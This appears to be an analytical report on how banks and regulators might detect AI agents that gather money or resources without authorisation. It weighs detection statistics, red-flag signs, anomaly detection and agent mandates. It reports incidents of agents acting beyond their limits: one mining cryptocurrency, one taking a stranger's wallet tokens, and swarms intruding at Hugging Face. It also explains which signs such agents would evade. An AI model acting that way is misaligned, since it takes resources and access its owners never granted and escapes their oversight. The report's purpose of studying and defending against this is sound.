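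ROME is a recorded case of real conduct of this kind, so people who favour waiting can no longer simply say that there are none. It also partly meets their weaker demand, that someone must have seen the sign and the conduct together, because the developers could match the firewall's alerts to the agent's logs. However, the sign was network traffic, so a cloud provider could base a monitoring rule on it but a bank could not, because no payment is known to have passed through a bank.

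The test wallet incident comes closer to involving money, but it probably would not have produced a bank record even with real currency. The model paid the network's fee directly from the wallet it had found, without a bank or exchange. An agent that takes small sums and immediately spends them on the same network might never deal with a firm that files SARs. The incident does show that a model can take another person's funds to finish an ordinary task, with no human thief involved, but it happened only once, in training, with tokens of almost no value.

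The Hugging Face intrusion has by far the strongest evidence. Both the victim and METR examined it, so its evidence ranks well above an ordinary developer's disclosure. It shows that agents can act together against instructions, outside the laboratory and on a large scale. The stolen credentials might count as "accounts" under the definition of misaligned accumulation. But the agents were after information about a test, and their conduct included no financial activity from which an analyst could derive a red flag.

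Unlike the other incidents, the bank reports describe agents that regulated institutions saw. They are also the weakest evidence of misalignment, because the sources are anonymous and most of the agents were apparently doing what customers wanted. The reports establish that agents now operate in ordinary accounts, where an unauthorised one could do damage, but not that any agent has taken money for itself.

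The four incidents involved different systems in different settings. One agent mined cryptocurrency, and another took a stranger's tokens. Hundreds coordinated the attack at Hugging Face while a company was testing them without its usual safeguards. The agents that already have bank logins are mostly consumer products. An agent with all of these traits would be alarming, but none of the incidents shows whether one agent is likely to combine them.

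The ROME incident also supports the worry that institutions will mistake the first cases for familiar problems. The developers had full access to their own servers and still first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. They changed their minds because the violations kept recurring and they could compare two sets of records. A bank that saw one odd payment would have had no repeated violations to notice and no second set of records to compare.

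No incident publicly known by 4 December 2026 changes this. Engadget's October article named other targets of misbehaving agents, including Australia's Medicare portal, several American federal agencies and RubyGems, a registry of software packages, but none was a financial institution. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises America's national banks, told Scripps News that banks had spent months strengthening their defences against AI agents, but Scripps News does not quote him on any case of an agent taking money.

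### What it means to have found no financial case

People who favour waiting may see the lack of a financial case as evidence that such cases are rare. That evidence is stronger if examiners have checked many accounts and were likely to recognise a real case.

Suppose a bank examines N accounts, and a share p of them are really under the control of a misaligned agent. The examination detects each real case with probability d. For any one account, the chance that it is a real case and the bank detects it is p × d. The chance that the bank finds nothing in all N accounts is then

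(1 − p × d)^N, which is approximately e^(−N × p × d) when p × d is small.

The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of finding nothing is one in twenty. At that value, N × p × d ≈ 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/(N × d).

As an invented example, suppose N is 200,000 and d is 0.1, meaning the bank recognises one real case in ten. The bound is then 3/20,000, or 0.015 per cent, about one account in 6,700. Finding no cases would still be compatible with up to about 30 misaligned agents among the accounts.

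| Chance of detecting a real case (d) | Upper bound on the rate | Cases compatible with finding none in 200,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 33,000 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 6,700 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 670 | 300 |

The last column is 3/d, so it would be the same for any large number of accounts. If the bank examined 400,000 accounts and again found nothing, the bound on the rate would halve, but there could still be about 30 undetected cases among those accounts. Only better detection reduces that number. The 30 is also an upper limit, and people who favour acting now cannot use it as an estimate, because zero cases would fit the result just as well.

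Finding no cases is still some evidence that none exist. If there were ten real cases and d, the chance of detecting each one, were 0.1, a bank would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time. If there were none, it would always find nothing. A clean result should therefore nearly triple the odds that there are no cases rather than ten. This gives some support to people who favour waiting, but it would not persuade anyone who had started out confident that such agents existed.

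The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The examined accounts are a fair sample of the accounts people care about.
- Every real case has the same chance of detection.
- The bank detects or misses each case independently of the others.
- Whenever the bank detects a case, it correctly identifies what it has found.

Banks mostly examine accounts that already seem suspicious, so their sample is not representative. If misaligned agents tend to set off ordinary fraud rules, they will be more common among the examined accounts than elsewhere, and the bound will be too high for the bank's customers as a whole. If the agents mostly make routine payments for servers, they will rarely appear among the examined accounts, and the bound will be too low.

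The most doubtful assumption is that the monitoring system catches or misses each agent independently. Many agents run on the same few models, so a system that misses one may miss all the others for the same reason. In the extreme case, the bank's rules have a 10 per cent chance of catching every such agent and a 90 per cent chance of catching none. The bank would then find nothing at least 90 per cent of the time, whether there were three such agents or three thousand, so a clean result would put no upper limit on the number. The real situation is probably between this extreme and full independence. People who expect a fault in a popular agent to appear in thousands of firms at once have particular reason to distrust the figure of 30, because detections would not be independent in that scenario.

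No real values of N and d are available either. No bank is publicly known to have searched a set of accounts for agents acting without their owners' permission, so N could be very small. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that a senior bank official told Axios that banks have difficulty telling one AI agent from another, and an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue. That suggests d is low, but one official's remark is not enough to put a number on it. Morgan Stanley's clean record should be given little weight until someone knows how well the bank could have recognised a misaligned agent.

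A case enters the public record only if it is disclosed as well as detected, and disclosure is unreliable. According to Nolan (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. If only half of all detected cases became public, outsiders would need to replace d with d × 0.5, and the illustrative 30 would become 60.

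Delay has a similar effect. The test-wallet incident took 91 days to discover and reached the press 21 days later, on 16 October. With the same 112-day delay, an incident in which an agent took money after mid-August 2026 would not have been in the public record by 4 December. Agents with access to bank accounts may well have become more common during those months, so the absence of reported cases is weakest as evidence for the period that matters most.

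An authority could measure d. With a bank's consent, researchers could have supervised agents run 50 test accounts among the ordinary ones, without telling the monitoring staff which they were. If the staff picked out five, the estimate of d would be about 10 per cent, although in a trial this small the true value could be from about 3 to 22 per cent. The number of real cases compatible with finding none would then range from about 14 to about 90. Even that wide range would be better than the present situation, where anyone can choose a value of d that suits their view.

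## Whether an indicator could tell a misaligned agent from an ordinary automated customer

A bank looking for misaligned agents has to distinguish them from customers who lawfully let software spend their money. An indicator helps only if the two groups' accounts look different, and lawful agents already pay in ways that would have seemed strange a few years ago.

### How lawful agents pay

In the simplest arrangement, delegated bank access, a customer gives an agent a username and password, and the bank receives the agent's instructions under the customer's own login. Many customers had done this, according to reports from October 2026. Payment companies are also building more formal routes. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* describes a Visa tool that lets agents pay by card and that more than 20 European banks were piloting. It also describes the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), under which an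 agent authorises a spending limit at the start and then makes many small payments within it.

An agent can also spend from a wallet of stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. The most widely used standard for this is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The agent requests something from a website, such as market data, and the site returns a price. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator then checks the signature, posts the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee. A developer funds the wallet beforehand, and the agent buys computing power, web data and code tools without asking anyone to approve each purchase (Grigera Naón, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, 2026).

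Automated treasuries are software that manages a company's own cash. They might move money between accounts, pay suppliers and decide when the company needs more in its current account. *Solana claims top spot on x402*, an article in the trade publication Solana Compass, reports that in August 2026 the finance company Ramp gave more than 70,000 business customers access to agent wallets that draw on corporate budgets. Nobody has reported how many of those customers use the wallets.

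Lawful agents differ in how much they decide for themselves. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in this area, distinguishes four levels of autonomy, from agents that only give advice to agents that run a whole portfolio within goals and limits that people set. Ordinary trading bots fall outside its definition of an agent because they follow fixed rules. A bank can rarely tell the two apart, since an instruction from a fixed script looks the same as one from an AI agent.

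The best-known counts of agent payments come from x402, because its payments are recorded on public blockchains that anyone can read. The analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87 per cent were for less than 10 cents.

x402 payments are a poor guide to the number of customers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, from 491,587 wallets. In 21 per cent of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money stayed in a completely closed group. Another 64 per cent stayed within groups of linked wallets, and only 15 per cent reached anyone outside. The study could narrow the value of independent trade only to between about $188,000 and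 $20.3 million.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigations company TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains. Excluding self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over some 16 months, appeared to come from agents. The estimate may be too low, because Hodge classified wallets that always pay the same price as scripts, and some real agents buy only one thing.

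None of these counts covers bank accounts or cards, and no sound figure exists for how many lawful agents pay through banks. *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents reported using or piloting agents, but the survey concerns the firms' own operations.

### Six signs and five kinds of account

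The six signs below are illustrations that no authority has issued, and the five accounts are hypothetical. A shopping agent buys groceries and flights for a household. A trading bot buys and sells cryptocurrency by fixed rules. An automated treasury pays the suppliers of a small software company. A criminal's agents move stolen money through a network of mule accounts. A misaligned agent manages a retailer's advertising, diverts some of the takings into a second account and rents servers. Each entry is a judgement about how often the account would show the sign.

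| Sign | Shopping agent | Trading bot | Automated treasury | Criminal mule network | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at all hours and at machine speed | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | Only if poorly disguised | Sometimes |
| Income goes mainly to cloud or compute providers | Rarely | Rarely | Often, at a software firm | Rarely | Only if it seeks computing power |
| No human appears at a verification step | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Depends on whose account it uses |
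| Account stays active after its operator has gone | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, while a firm closes | Sometimes, in purchased accounts | Sometimes |
| Linked accounts opened with synthetic identities | No | No | No | Often | Only if it can pass identity checks |
| Payments circulate among agents | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes, between subsidiaries | Often | Rarely |

### Signs of automation

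Ling and colleagues used real payments to test whether activity at all hours is a useful red flag. For each wallet with at least 50 payments, they measured how strongly its activity rose and fell over the day, where zero means the same rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for wallets that paid services advertised in a public catalogue, 0.12 for wallets in linked groups, and 0.08 for wallets that paid themselves or belonged to closed groups. A randomly chosen wallet from the catalogue's customers would score higher than one from the self-paying and closed groups about 85 per cent of the time.

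The daily rhythm of the payments is therefore some evidence of whether human demand drives them. A household's shopping agent would mostly pass this test, because it buys when someone asks it to. But the retailer's agent would also pass if it diverted money only while running the owner's campaigns. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test tokens did so while working on an assigned task, and an agent like that is active at the times its user gives it work.

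An account can also be obviously automated without revealing much else. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet on Base that bought something about three times a second for 52 days, never pausing for more than a few minutes, and made 13.2 million payments, all to one address. Any monitoring rule for machine speed would flag this wallet, but Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, points out that the ledger does not record whether an AI is behind it. The ledger also does not record what the wallet's owner permitted.

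Spending on computing power is more closely connected to misaligned accumulation, but lawful developers now fund wallets specifically to buy it. A small software company may also send most of its income to a cloud provider while the founders pay themselves from another account. An agent would not show this sign if it saved its money or, like the model with the test tokens, spent it on something else. The sign would probably work best for customers in unrelated trades, such as a florist whose second account pays only for servers.

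### Signs of crime

Only one of the six signs, linked accounts under synthetic identities, would not normally appear in any of the lawful accounts. It helps identify the mule network, but mainly because the names are invented, and FinCEN's red flags for deepfake fraud already cover forged identities. A misaligned agent that uses its owner's existing accounts may never show this sign.

The links alone are much less useful. A company that provides wallets for customers' agents may fund all of them from one central account, and Ling and colleagues note that a group of wallets faking trade shows the same pattern. They also explain that identical small amounts and regular timing, which investigators use to find fake trading elsewhere, are weak evidence here because an agent that pays a tenth of a cent for every request will produce both.

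Ling and colleagues mainly test whether money ever reaches anyone outside the payer's control. In one linked group, wallets made 31.6 million payments to a central address, which received about $416,000 and returned 98 per cent of it to the wallet that had funded the payers. In November 2025 three other wallets paid themselves some 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of one another. Some public rankings list services by number of payments, and facilitators cover the network fees, so an operator can inflate its count almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees.

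Circulating payments could also conceal stolen money. Business Standard's *Global governance gap* (2026) describes agents that gamble against each other with illegal funds so the winners can cash out. A misaligned agent has less reason to send money in circles, unless several copies share a budget. If the retailer's agent pays a real cloud company that is independent of it, the agent would pass the test Ling and colleagues consider the most reliable, because that test checks for fake trade and the agent's purchases are real.

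### A missing human and a missing permission

An ordinary customer may fail a verification step because a trading bot's owner is on a flight or a company's finance director takes the bank's call for a scam. A mule network can pass by using the people it recruited or by faking them. GCFFC reports that AI is defeating the identity checks banks use when they open accounts. A misaligned agent working inside its owner's account would pass easily, because the owner is real and will answer the bank's call.

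What the bank asks the owner therefore matters more than whether the owner appears, because confirming that a person exists does not show that they authorised the agent's actions. If the bank asks, "Did you approve this second account?", a surprised answer would be better evidence of unauthorised action than any pattern of payments. That evidence is still imperfect, since owners forget what they agreed to and some deny purchases they regret. A bank also cannot ask about every payment, so it would need another reason to call.

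Hodge notes that on x402 no human reviews a payment between the agent signing it and the facilitator posting it, so there may be no step at which to ask about it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates work on risks to the global financial system, wants more human involvement in the agents that financial firms run themselves. Its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, calls on firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). If customers' agents followed a similar rule, a large payment with no recorded approval would stand out.

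An account that stays active after its operator has gone is also closely related to authorisation, because permission normally lapses when a person dies or a company ceases to exist. Banks can check for this in death notices and company registers. But a trading bot will keep trading after its owner's death if nobody switches it off, and a shopping agent may go on renewing subscriptions. These agents no longer have permission, but they aren't accumulating anything for themselves. The sign would also miss the retailer's agent, whose owner is alive and still in business. It is nearly useless on a public blockchain, where an observer usually does not know who the operator was.

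None of the six signs reliably detects missing authorisation, and rewording them would not fix this. Two retailers' agents might each open a second account, move $400 a week into it and rent the same servers, one with its owner's approval and the other without. If the bank holds only the payments, logins and application forms, its files on the two could be identical, and no rule based on those files could tell them apart. An indicator can still help if unauthorised agents tend to behave differently from authorised ones, but someone would have to measure that difference, and it could change with the next model.

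### What rarity does to a good sign

In an invented example, a bank has 200,000 lawful automated accounts and two controlled by misaligned agents. Each misaligned account has a 90 per cent chance of being active at all hours, and each lawful one has a 50 per cent chance. On average, this indicator would flag 1.8 misaligned accounts and 100,000 lawful ones, or about 55,600 false flags for each true one.

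The bank then adds a second sign, spending on computing power, which appears in half of the misaligned accounts and 0.5 per cent of the lawful ones. If the two signs are independent, the combination flags 0.9 misaligned accounts (2 × 0.9 × 0.5) and 500 lawful ones (200,000 × 0.5 × 0.005), or about 560 false flags for each true one.

Likelihood ratios give the same result. A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of misaligned accounts that show it divided by the share of lawful accounts that do. The ratio is 1.8 for activity at all hours and 100 for spending on computing power. The odds that an account is misaligned start at 1 to 100,000, and multiplying them by both ratios gives about 1 to 560. Almost all of the improvement comes from the spending on computing power. For one flag in ten to be correct, the bank would need more independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 62.

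The signs are probably not independent, because they share causes. A lawful company that runs software all night will often need many servers, so the same business explains both its activity at all hours and its cloud bill. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption about lawful accounts | Lawful accounts flagged | Misaligned accounts flagged | False flags for each true one |
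|---|---|---|---|
| Activity at all hours is the only sign | 100,000 | 1.8 | About 55,600 |
| 0.5 per cent spend mainly on computing; the signs are independent | 500 | 0.9 | About 560 |
| 0.5 per cent spend mainly on computing; all of them are active at all hours | 1,000 | 0.9 | About 1,100 |
| 5 per cent spend mainly on computing; the signs are independent | 5,000 | 0.9 | About 5,600 |

In this example, overlap between the signs can at most double the number of false flags, because only 1,000 lawful accounts spend mainly on computing. A wrong estimate of that number would matter more. If the bank took the 0.5 per cent from all its business customers, including hairdressers and plumbers, the share among automated accounts could easily be ten times higher. The bank would have to measure the share among the accounts it intends to search.

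Adding more signs of automation would hardly help. If the same 100,000 of 200,000 lawful accounts showed both activity at all hours and payments at exact intervals, requiring both signs would still flag all 100,000. An analyst who assumed the signs were independent would multiply 50 per cent by 50 per cent and expect to flag only 50,000.

A ratio of 560 false flags to each true one means about 500 flagged accounts, few enough for a large bank to review once. The bank would have about a 70 per cent chance of flagging at least one of the two misaligned agents, provided that flagging one doesn't affect its chance of flagging the other. The reviewers might still not recognise the agent. The drawbacks described in the case for waiting would grow if thousands of banks repeated the search every month and closed accounts instead of questioning their owners. The ratio also depends on the invented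 figure of two misaligned agents. With 30, the upper limit from the earlier example of a clean search, there would be about 37 false flags for each true one.

### Anomaly detection without a typology

A bank could look for accounts that have become unusual instead of trying to describe a misaligned agent. Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for an account, or for a group of similar accounts, and raises an alert when activity departs from it. The retailer's agent might trigger an alert the first time it pays for servers. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) describes how older systems match activity against known risk indicators, while newer ones infer patterns from data, often without a fixed definition of suspicious behaviour. Some of these newer systems aim specifically to find laundering methods that nobody has labelled.

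A bank can start using this approach now, without waiting for an official typology, and there is no published list for an agent to read. The approach would also alert staff to some frauds and mistakes, so the effort would not be wasted if misaligned agents turned out to be very rare.

However, the software needs a stable baseline of normal behaviour, and lawful agents do not provide one yet. In late 2025 the median new x402 wallet held its first deposit for 73 days before paying for anything, according to Chainalysis figures that Grigera Naón reports. Less than a year later, the median wait was 18 minutes. A system trained on the earlier wallets would have flagged most of the later ones as unusual. Retraining it often would reduce these false alarms, but might also make it treat misaligned behaviour as normal once that behaviour had become common. An agent that had diverted money since the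 account opened would also be hard to catch, because the diversions would be part of the account's normal history.

Unusual accounts are also mostly innocent, so the base-rate problem remains. If the bank reviewed the most unusual 0.5 per cent of its 200,000 automated accounts, it would have 1,000 to examine, and the two misaligned ones might not be among them.

Nobody could easily check the results either. Ling and colleagues trained three kinds of model on hand-labelled examples, then applied them to 457,400 wallets they could not assign to any group. A majority of the models classified about 88 per cent of those wallets as behaving like fake trade. The confidence interval was less than a quarter of a percentage point wide, but it measured only statistical precision. Ling and colleagues warn that the labellers may have shared a stereotype of fake trade, which the models would then have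 learned. A bank whose staff labelled examples of "agents that look misaligned" would face the same problem.

Pavlidis and colleagues are more concerned about the people whose accounts the software flags. Complex models can be hard to interpret, and the tools that explain them usually give only approximations. Past bias in the data can make some groups or regions look more suspicious than others. Staff who review thousands of alerts may defer to the software, and the rule against telling customers about a suspicion then keeps customers from correcting a mistake. Customers accused of matching a published red flag can at least find out what it is, which gives them much more to respond to than a model's finding that their account looks unusual.

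### Giving agents an identity and a mandate

Registered authority would supply the missing information. The retailer would give the bank a mandate allowing the agent to spend up to $2,000 a month with three named advertising companies until 31 March. The agent would sign each payment with its own digital key, and the bank would compare the payment with the mandate. An application for a second account or a payment to a server company would fall outside the mandate, so the bank could refuse it or ask the retailer. The bank would not need a typology or a theory of the agent's motives. An authorised agent that made a mistake would trigger the same check, which most owners would probably welcome.

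Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, uses the phrase "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks already make. Gong argues that checking whether a person or account had authority is no longer enough, because every important step has to stay within the mandate of the person or firm the agent acts for. Acting outside that mandate is very close to the definition of misaligned accumulation.

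Parts of such a system exist. Hodge describes Google's AP2 standard as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchases. Mao and colleagues say that ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, includes identity checks for agents, spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority. As of early 2026, they found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 and only limited use of ERC-8004. The FCA's planned framework for agentic finance would also cover identity and delegated authority.

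The main weakness is that most participants do not use the existing registries, and Hodge notes that nobody verifies the claims of those who do. Suppose the agents behind 80 per cent of the bank's 200,000 lawful automated accounts were registered and the two misaligned agents were not. The bank would have 40,000 lawful unregistered accounts, or 20,000 for each misaligned one. If 99.9 per cent were registered, there would be 100 for each. A missing registration is informative only when almost every lawful customer has registered, which probably requires a legal duty or a bank that refuses unregistered agents.

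Even a legal duty would not cover every payment. An agent that logs in with its owner's password looks like the owner, so the bank may not realise it should ask for a mandate. Gong expects decentralised finance, where blockchain programs replace banks and brokers, to be the first testing ground for agents, because a software-controlled wallet can take part without opening an account. A bank's registry would not include those wallets, and participants at GCFFC's summit found that no institution has taken on identifying who controls a crypto wallet.

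Mandates can also be too vague or too easy to change. A mandate to "grow the business" permits almost anything. The FSB warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, and a mandate that lists only amounts and suppliers would allow a purchase that served the wrong purpose. An agent with full control of its owner's account might extend its own limits, so the bank would have to confirm any change with the owner through a channel the agent cannot use. When one agent hires another, someone must also decide how much of the first agent's authority the second receives.

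These checks would take up small firms' time and reduce their flexibility. An owner who had to approve every new supplier might reasonably see little point in having an agent. Looser limits would be more convenient but would make unauthorised spending easier, so the right limits would differ between a household and a corporate treasury.

A registry would also make weak signs of automation more useful. Activity at all hours cannot show that an agent is misaligned, but it can show that software is probably running the account. If the owner has not registered an agent, the bank could ask them to register the software or switch it off. Many owners would reply that they had forgotten about a harmless program, and a few might say they had never approved one.

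## Which first incident would lead to an official typology

The first official typology of misaligned accumulation is most likely to start with similar reports from several institutions, or with a loss so large that officials feel they have to respond. It will probably not start with a conviction, because no court can convict an AI system.

### Whom a prosecutor could charge

The main American laundering offence, section 1956 of Title 18 of the US Code, applies to someone who knows that money comes from a crime and moves it for certain purposes, such as hiding its source. FATF's standards also require intent or knowledge, which courts may infer from the circumstances. Countries can also prosecute companies, but a court normally works out what a company knew from what its staff knew. A court would have trouble treating information in an AI agent's logs as the company's knowledge, because the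 agent is not a member of staff.

Laundering also requires an earlier crime that produced the money. Theft and fraud normally need a person who meant to take something or deceive someone. In the retailer example, where the agent diverts $400 a week into a second account, there may be no such person. The money might then not be the proceeds of crime, in which case moving it could not be laundering.

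That changes once a person finds out about the money. Suppose the retailer's bookkeeper discovers the second account in June and quietly starts spending from it. A prosecutor could charge her with theft, and with laundering if she disguised where the money came from. The first "AI case" to reach a court may well be about what a person did after discovering an agent's money.

A developer or operator who only suspected a problem would be harder to charge. American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge if a defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An engineer who received repeated warnings about strange payments and switched the warnings off might meet that test. Never reading the logs probably would not be enough, because it looks more like negligence, which is mostly a matter for civil courts and regulators.

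Courts would classify the case by what the person did. It would be a hacking case if an operator encouraged an agent to use stolen passwords, or a bank fraud case if the operator approved false statements on an account application. If victims sued a developer for careless design, the result could be a civil judgment that a financial crime analyst might never read. Anyone who later searched court records for prosecutions involving misaligned AI would have to recognise them from the facts of each case.

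### What a suspicious activity report would record

A bank can file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on much weaker grounds than a prosecutor needs. FinCEN's July alert on student aid fraud lists several, including that a transaction "lacks a business or apparent lawful purpose". A payment company could apply that ground to the retailer's second account without deciding whether anyone had criminal intent. Institutions may also voluntarily report suspicious payments of any size, with the same protection from liability.

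The form still has a field for the subject, the person or company the report is about. The payment company could name the retailer, who holds the account but may have done nothing wrong. It could name the AI developer, if it knew which one, but the developer may have had no contact with the account. Or it could tick the box for unavailable subject details and describe the software in the narrative. Ticking the box would be most accurate, but a detective who searched the database by name would then miss the report. Analysts could try to link these reports through internet addresses, but an agent on a rented server may share its address range with thousands of lawful customers.

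Having no suspect also slows reporting. A bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects suspicious facts, and up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. The banking regulators' rules have long set the threshold for reporting a suspected crime at $5,000 when the bank has a suspect and $25,000 when it does not. At $400 a week, the retailer's agent would reach $5,000 in 13 weeks but would need well over a year to reach $25,000. If the bank suspects laundering, the $5,000 threshold applies with or without a suspect, so when it must report depends largely on how its staff interpret the account.

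### What prompted the alerts of 2026

FinCEN has not published a test for when a pattern warrants an alert, but it gave some reasons for its 2026 alerts in the alerts themselves and in related announcements. The table compares three of these alerts, using FinCEN's text on student aid, its announcement on scam centres, a Mondaq summary of the scam-centre alert, and EconoTimes' account of the October alert on payments directed by foreign agents.

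| Stated ground | Student aid fraud, 24 July | Scam centres, 3 September | Foreign agents' payments, 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from institutions | One source among several | 33,904 reports, covering about $12.7 billion | More than $8 billion over five years, with no count of separate payments |
| Losses | None totalled; the Education Department says it prevented $1 billion in fraud in 2025 | Victims told the FBI they lost $7.2 billion in 2025, up from $907 million in 2021 | None confirmed |
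| Political priority | Executive order of March 2025 on fraud against the government | Executive order of March 2026 on cybercrime and fraud | White House Task Force to Eliminate Fraud |
| Another agency's information | Education Department's inspector general and the FBI | FBI | An action by Britain's FCA in June 2026 |

All three alerts had political backing. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Issues Alert on Fraud Schemes Targeting Federal Student Aid* presented the July alert as the latest step in the administration's campaign against benefits fraud. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the October alert in St. Cloud, Minnesota, a day after the FBI had searched premises and arrested four people over alleged Medicaid fraud. Newsroom America's *Bessent Unveils Minnesota Fraud Crackdown as FBI Arrests Four* (2026), which is compiled from Treasury and FinCEN releases, describes no link between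 those arrests and payments by foreign agents. Politics may therefore have influenced the timing more than any change in the payments did.

A president can also order Treasury to issue red flags. According to Mondaq's *Following The Money* (2026), Executive Order 14406 highlighted the use of cross-border transfers in human trafficking and directed Treasury to issue related red flags and typologies. A similar order on AI agents could come before the first SAR.

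The volume of reports is harder to interpret, because many arrive after FinCEN has issued a warning. The 33,904 scam reports start on 8 September 2023, the day FinCEN published its previous alert on the subject. An August 2026 analysis of human smuggling used 67,540 reports, all containing a code that FinCEN introduced in a 2023 alert. Institutions filed nearly 100 SARs about student aid in the three months after the July alert, according to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Treasury Identifies $270 Million In Suspicious Activity*. FinCEN linked them to more than 20,000 potentially suspicious transactions, worth about $270 million, and referred its findings to investigators.

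An authority that waits for many reports before issuing a warning may therefore be waiting for reports that the warning itself would prompt. This supports acting early, but only up to a point. FinCEN already had convictions for student aid fraud when it asked banks to report it, so it knew they would be looking for something real.

The student aid figures also show that the number of reports can be a poor measure of the money involved. Fewer than 100 reports covered $270 million, an average of at least $2.7 million each. In the smuggling data, money services businesses filed about 97 per cent of the reports, but these contained only 10.6 per cent of the suspicious money. An authority that set its threshold by value instead of number would therefore rely mostly on reports from banks rather than from money services businesses.

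An official typology does not seem to require confirmed losses. The October total can include attempted payments, transfers between accounts and updates to earlier reports, so it may count some of the money more than once. The larger scam estimates from the United Nations also can't be compared to measure growth. National Law Review's *FinCEN’s $13 Billion Scam Center Alert* (2026) describes them as having "ballooned" from between $18 billion and $37 billion in 2023 to between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion. However, the first range is criminals' profits in East and Southeast Asia, while the second is victims' losses and also covers Australia and New Zealand.

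These comparisons cover only methods that received an alert. FinCEN may have received just as many reports about other methods without publishing anything about them, and officials may have had reasons they did not give. Still, each alert drew on some reported conduct and some information from another agency. No public agency is known to have a count of misaligned accumulation cases that FinCEN could cite.

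### Five hypothetical first incidents

The table applies those grounds to five invented incidents, and every entry is a judgement. A "private notice" is a non-public advisory or a closed briefing for selected institutions.

| First incident | Who would notice | Where the report would go | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent in a laboratory test takes $40,000 in real cryptocurrency | The developer's staff or the wallet's owner | The developer's own records; the police, if the owner complains | A private notice at most |
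| An agent opens an account at a payment company in its user's name | The company's fraud staff | A SAR to the national FIU | Nothing at first; a private notice if the developer's logs confirm it |
| Twelve institutions report similar accounts within six months | The FIU's analysts | SARs to the same FIU | A national alert |
| A wallet pays for its own computing and nobody can trace an operator | A blockchain analysis firm or the computing supplier | A client or the police; a SAR only if an exchange handles the money | A passage in a FATF report, without indicators |
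| A popular agent diverts $300 million from firms in several countries | The firms, then the press | Police, FIUs and AI regulators | A national alert within weeks, and a FATF report later |

The laboratory theft would resemble the test-wallet incident of June 2026, except that the loss would matter to the money's owner. Investigators might get a full record of the agent's reasoning but almost no warning signs that a bank could watch for. If the developer repaid the owner promptly, the police might never receive a complaint. A private notice would be more useful if the agent sent the money to an exchange, because the exchange would have records that other exchanges could compare with their own.

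In the case of the unauthorised account, the payment company would telephone the user, who would not recognise the account, and an employee would file a SAR for identity theft. If the employee also asked whether the user had given any software access to the business, the answer might lead to the agent. Otherwise FinCEN would receive only a report of identity theft. Even if FinCEN learned what had happened, it might prefer to tell payment companies privately which identity check the agent had passed, to avoid publicising the weakness.

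Similar reports from twelve institutions would fit FinCEN's usual practice best. Analysts would need something that connects the reports, such as the same server addresses, identical wording on applications or the same agent product in every narrative. Twelve reports might be enough, since FinCEN has no published minimum. FinCEN took one to two years to turn the first deepfake reports into an alert, and an alert based on these reports might take about as long, or less if a developer confirmed the pattern from its logs. FATF would probably get involved only after other countries sent cases of their own.

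The self-funding wallet is technically possible. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a language model can directly control a wallet's private keys. Such an agent could pay for its computing through x402. However, it may still have an operator whom nobody can trace. A developer who values privacy could fund the wallet, start the agent and stay silent, and the public ledger would look the same as if there were no operator. Investigators could trace the first deposit and check whether any money ever goes to someone other than a supplier. They could also ask the supplier to suspend the servers and see who complains. If nobody did, that would be some evidence that no person depended on the agent, although a criminal operator would also have reason to stay silent.

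It is also unclear which FIU would be responsible, because the wallet has no bank, customer file or country. FATF would be a natural body to take this up, as it has already described agents that launder money for criminals. But it depends on its members for cases, and would probably give a single untraceable wallet only a paragraph in a report about cryptocurrency.

A large public loss would produce the quickest response. In October 2023, FinCEN published an alert on the financing of Hamas 13 days after the group's attack on Israel. FinCEN could draw on many years of work on terrorist financing, whereas an alert on misaligned agents would rest on a single incident that the developer was still investigating. ROME's developers first blamed their agent's cryptocurrency mining on a wrong setting or an outside intruder. A regulator acting quickly could also misidentify the cause, and its alert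 would spread the error to every bank in the country.

The first incident might also lead to no financial alert. If the developer could switch off the faulty agent everywhere within a day, banks would have nothing left to look for. Officials might treat the incident as a product defect, with refunds and a software fix, and leave any warning to the cybersecurity agencies.

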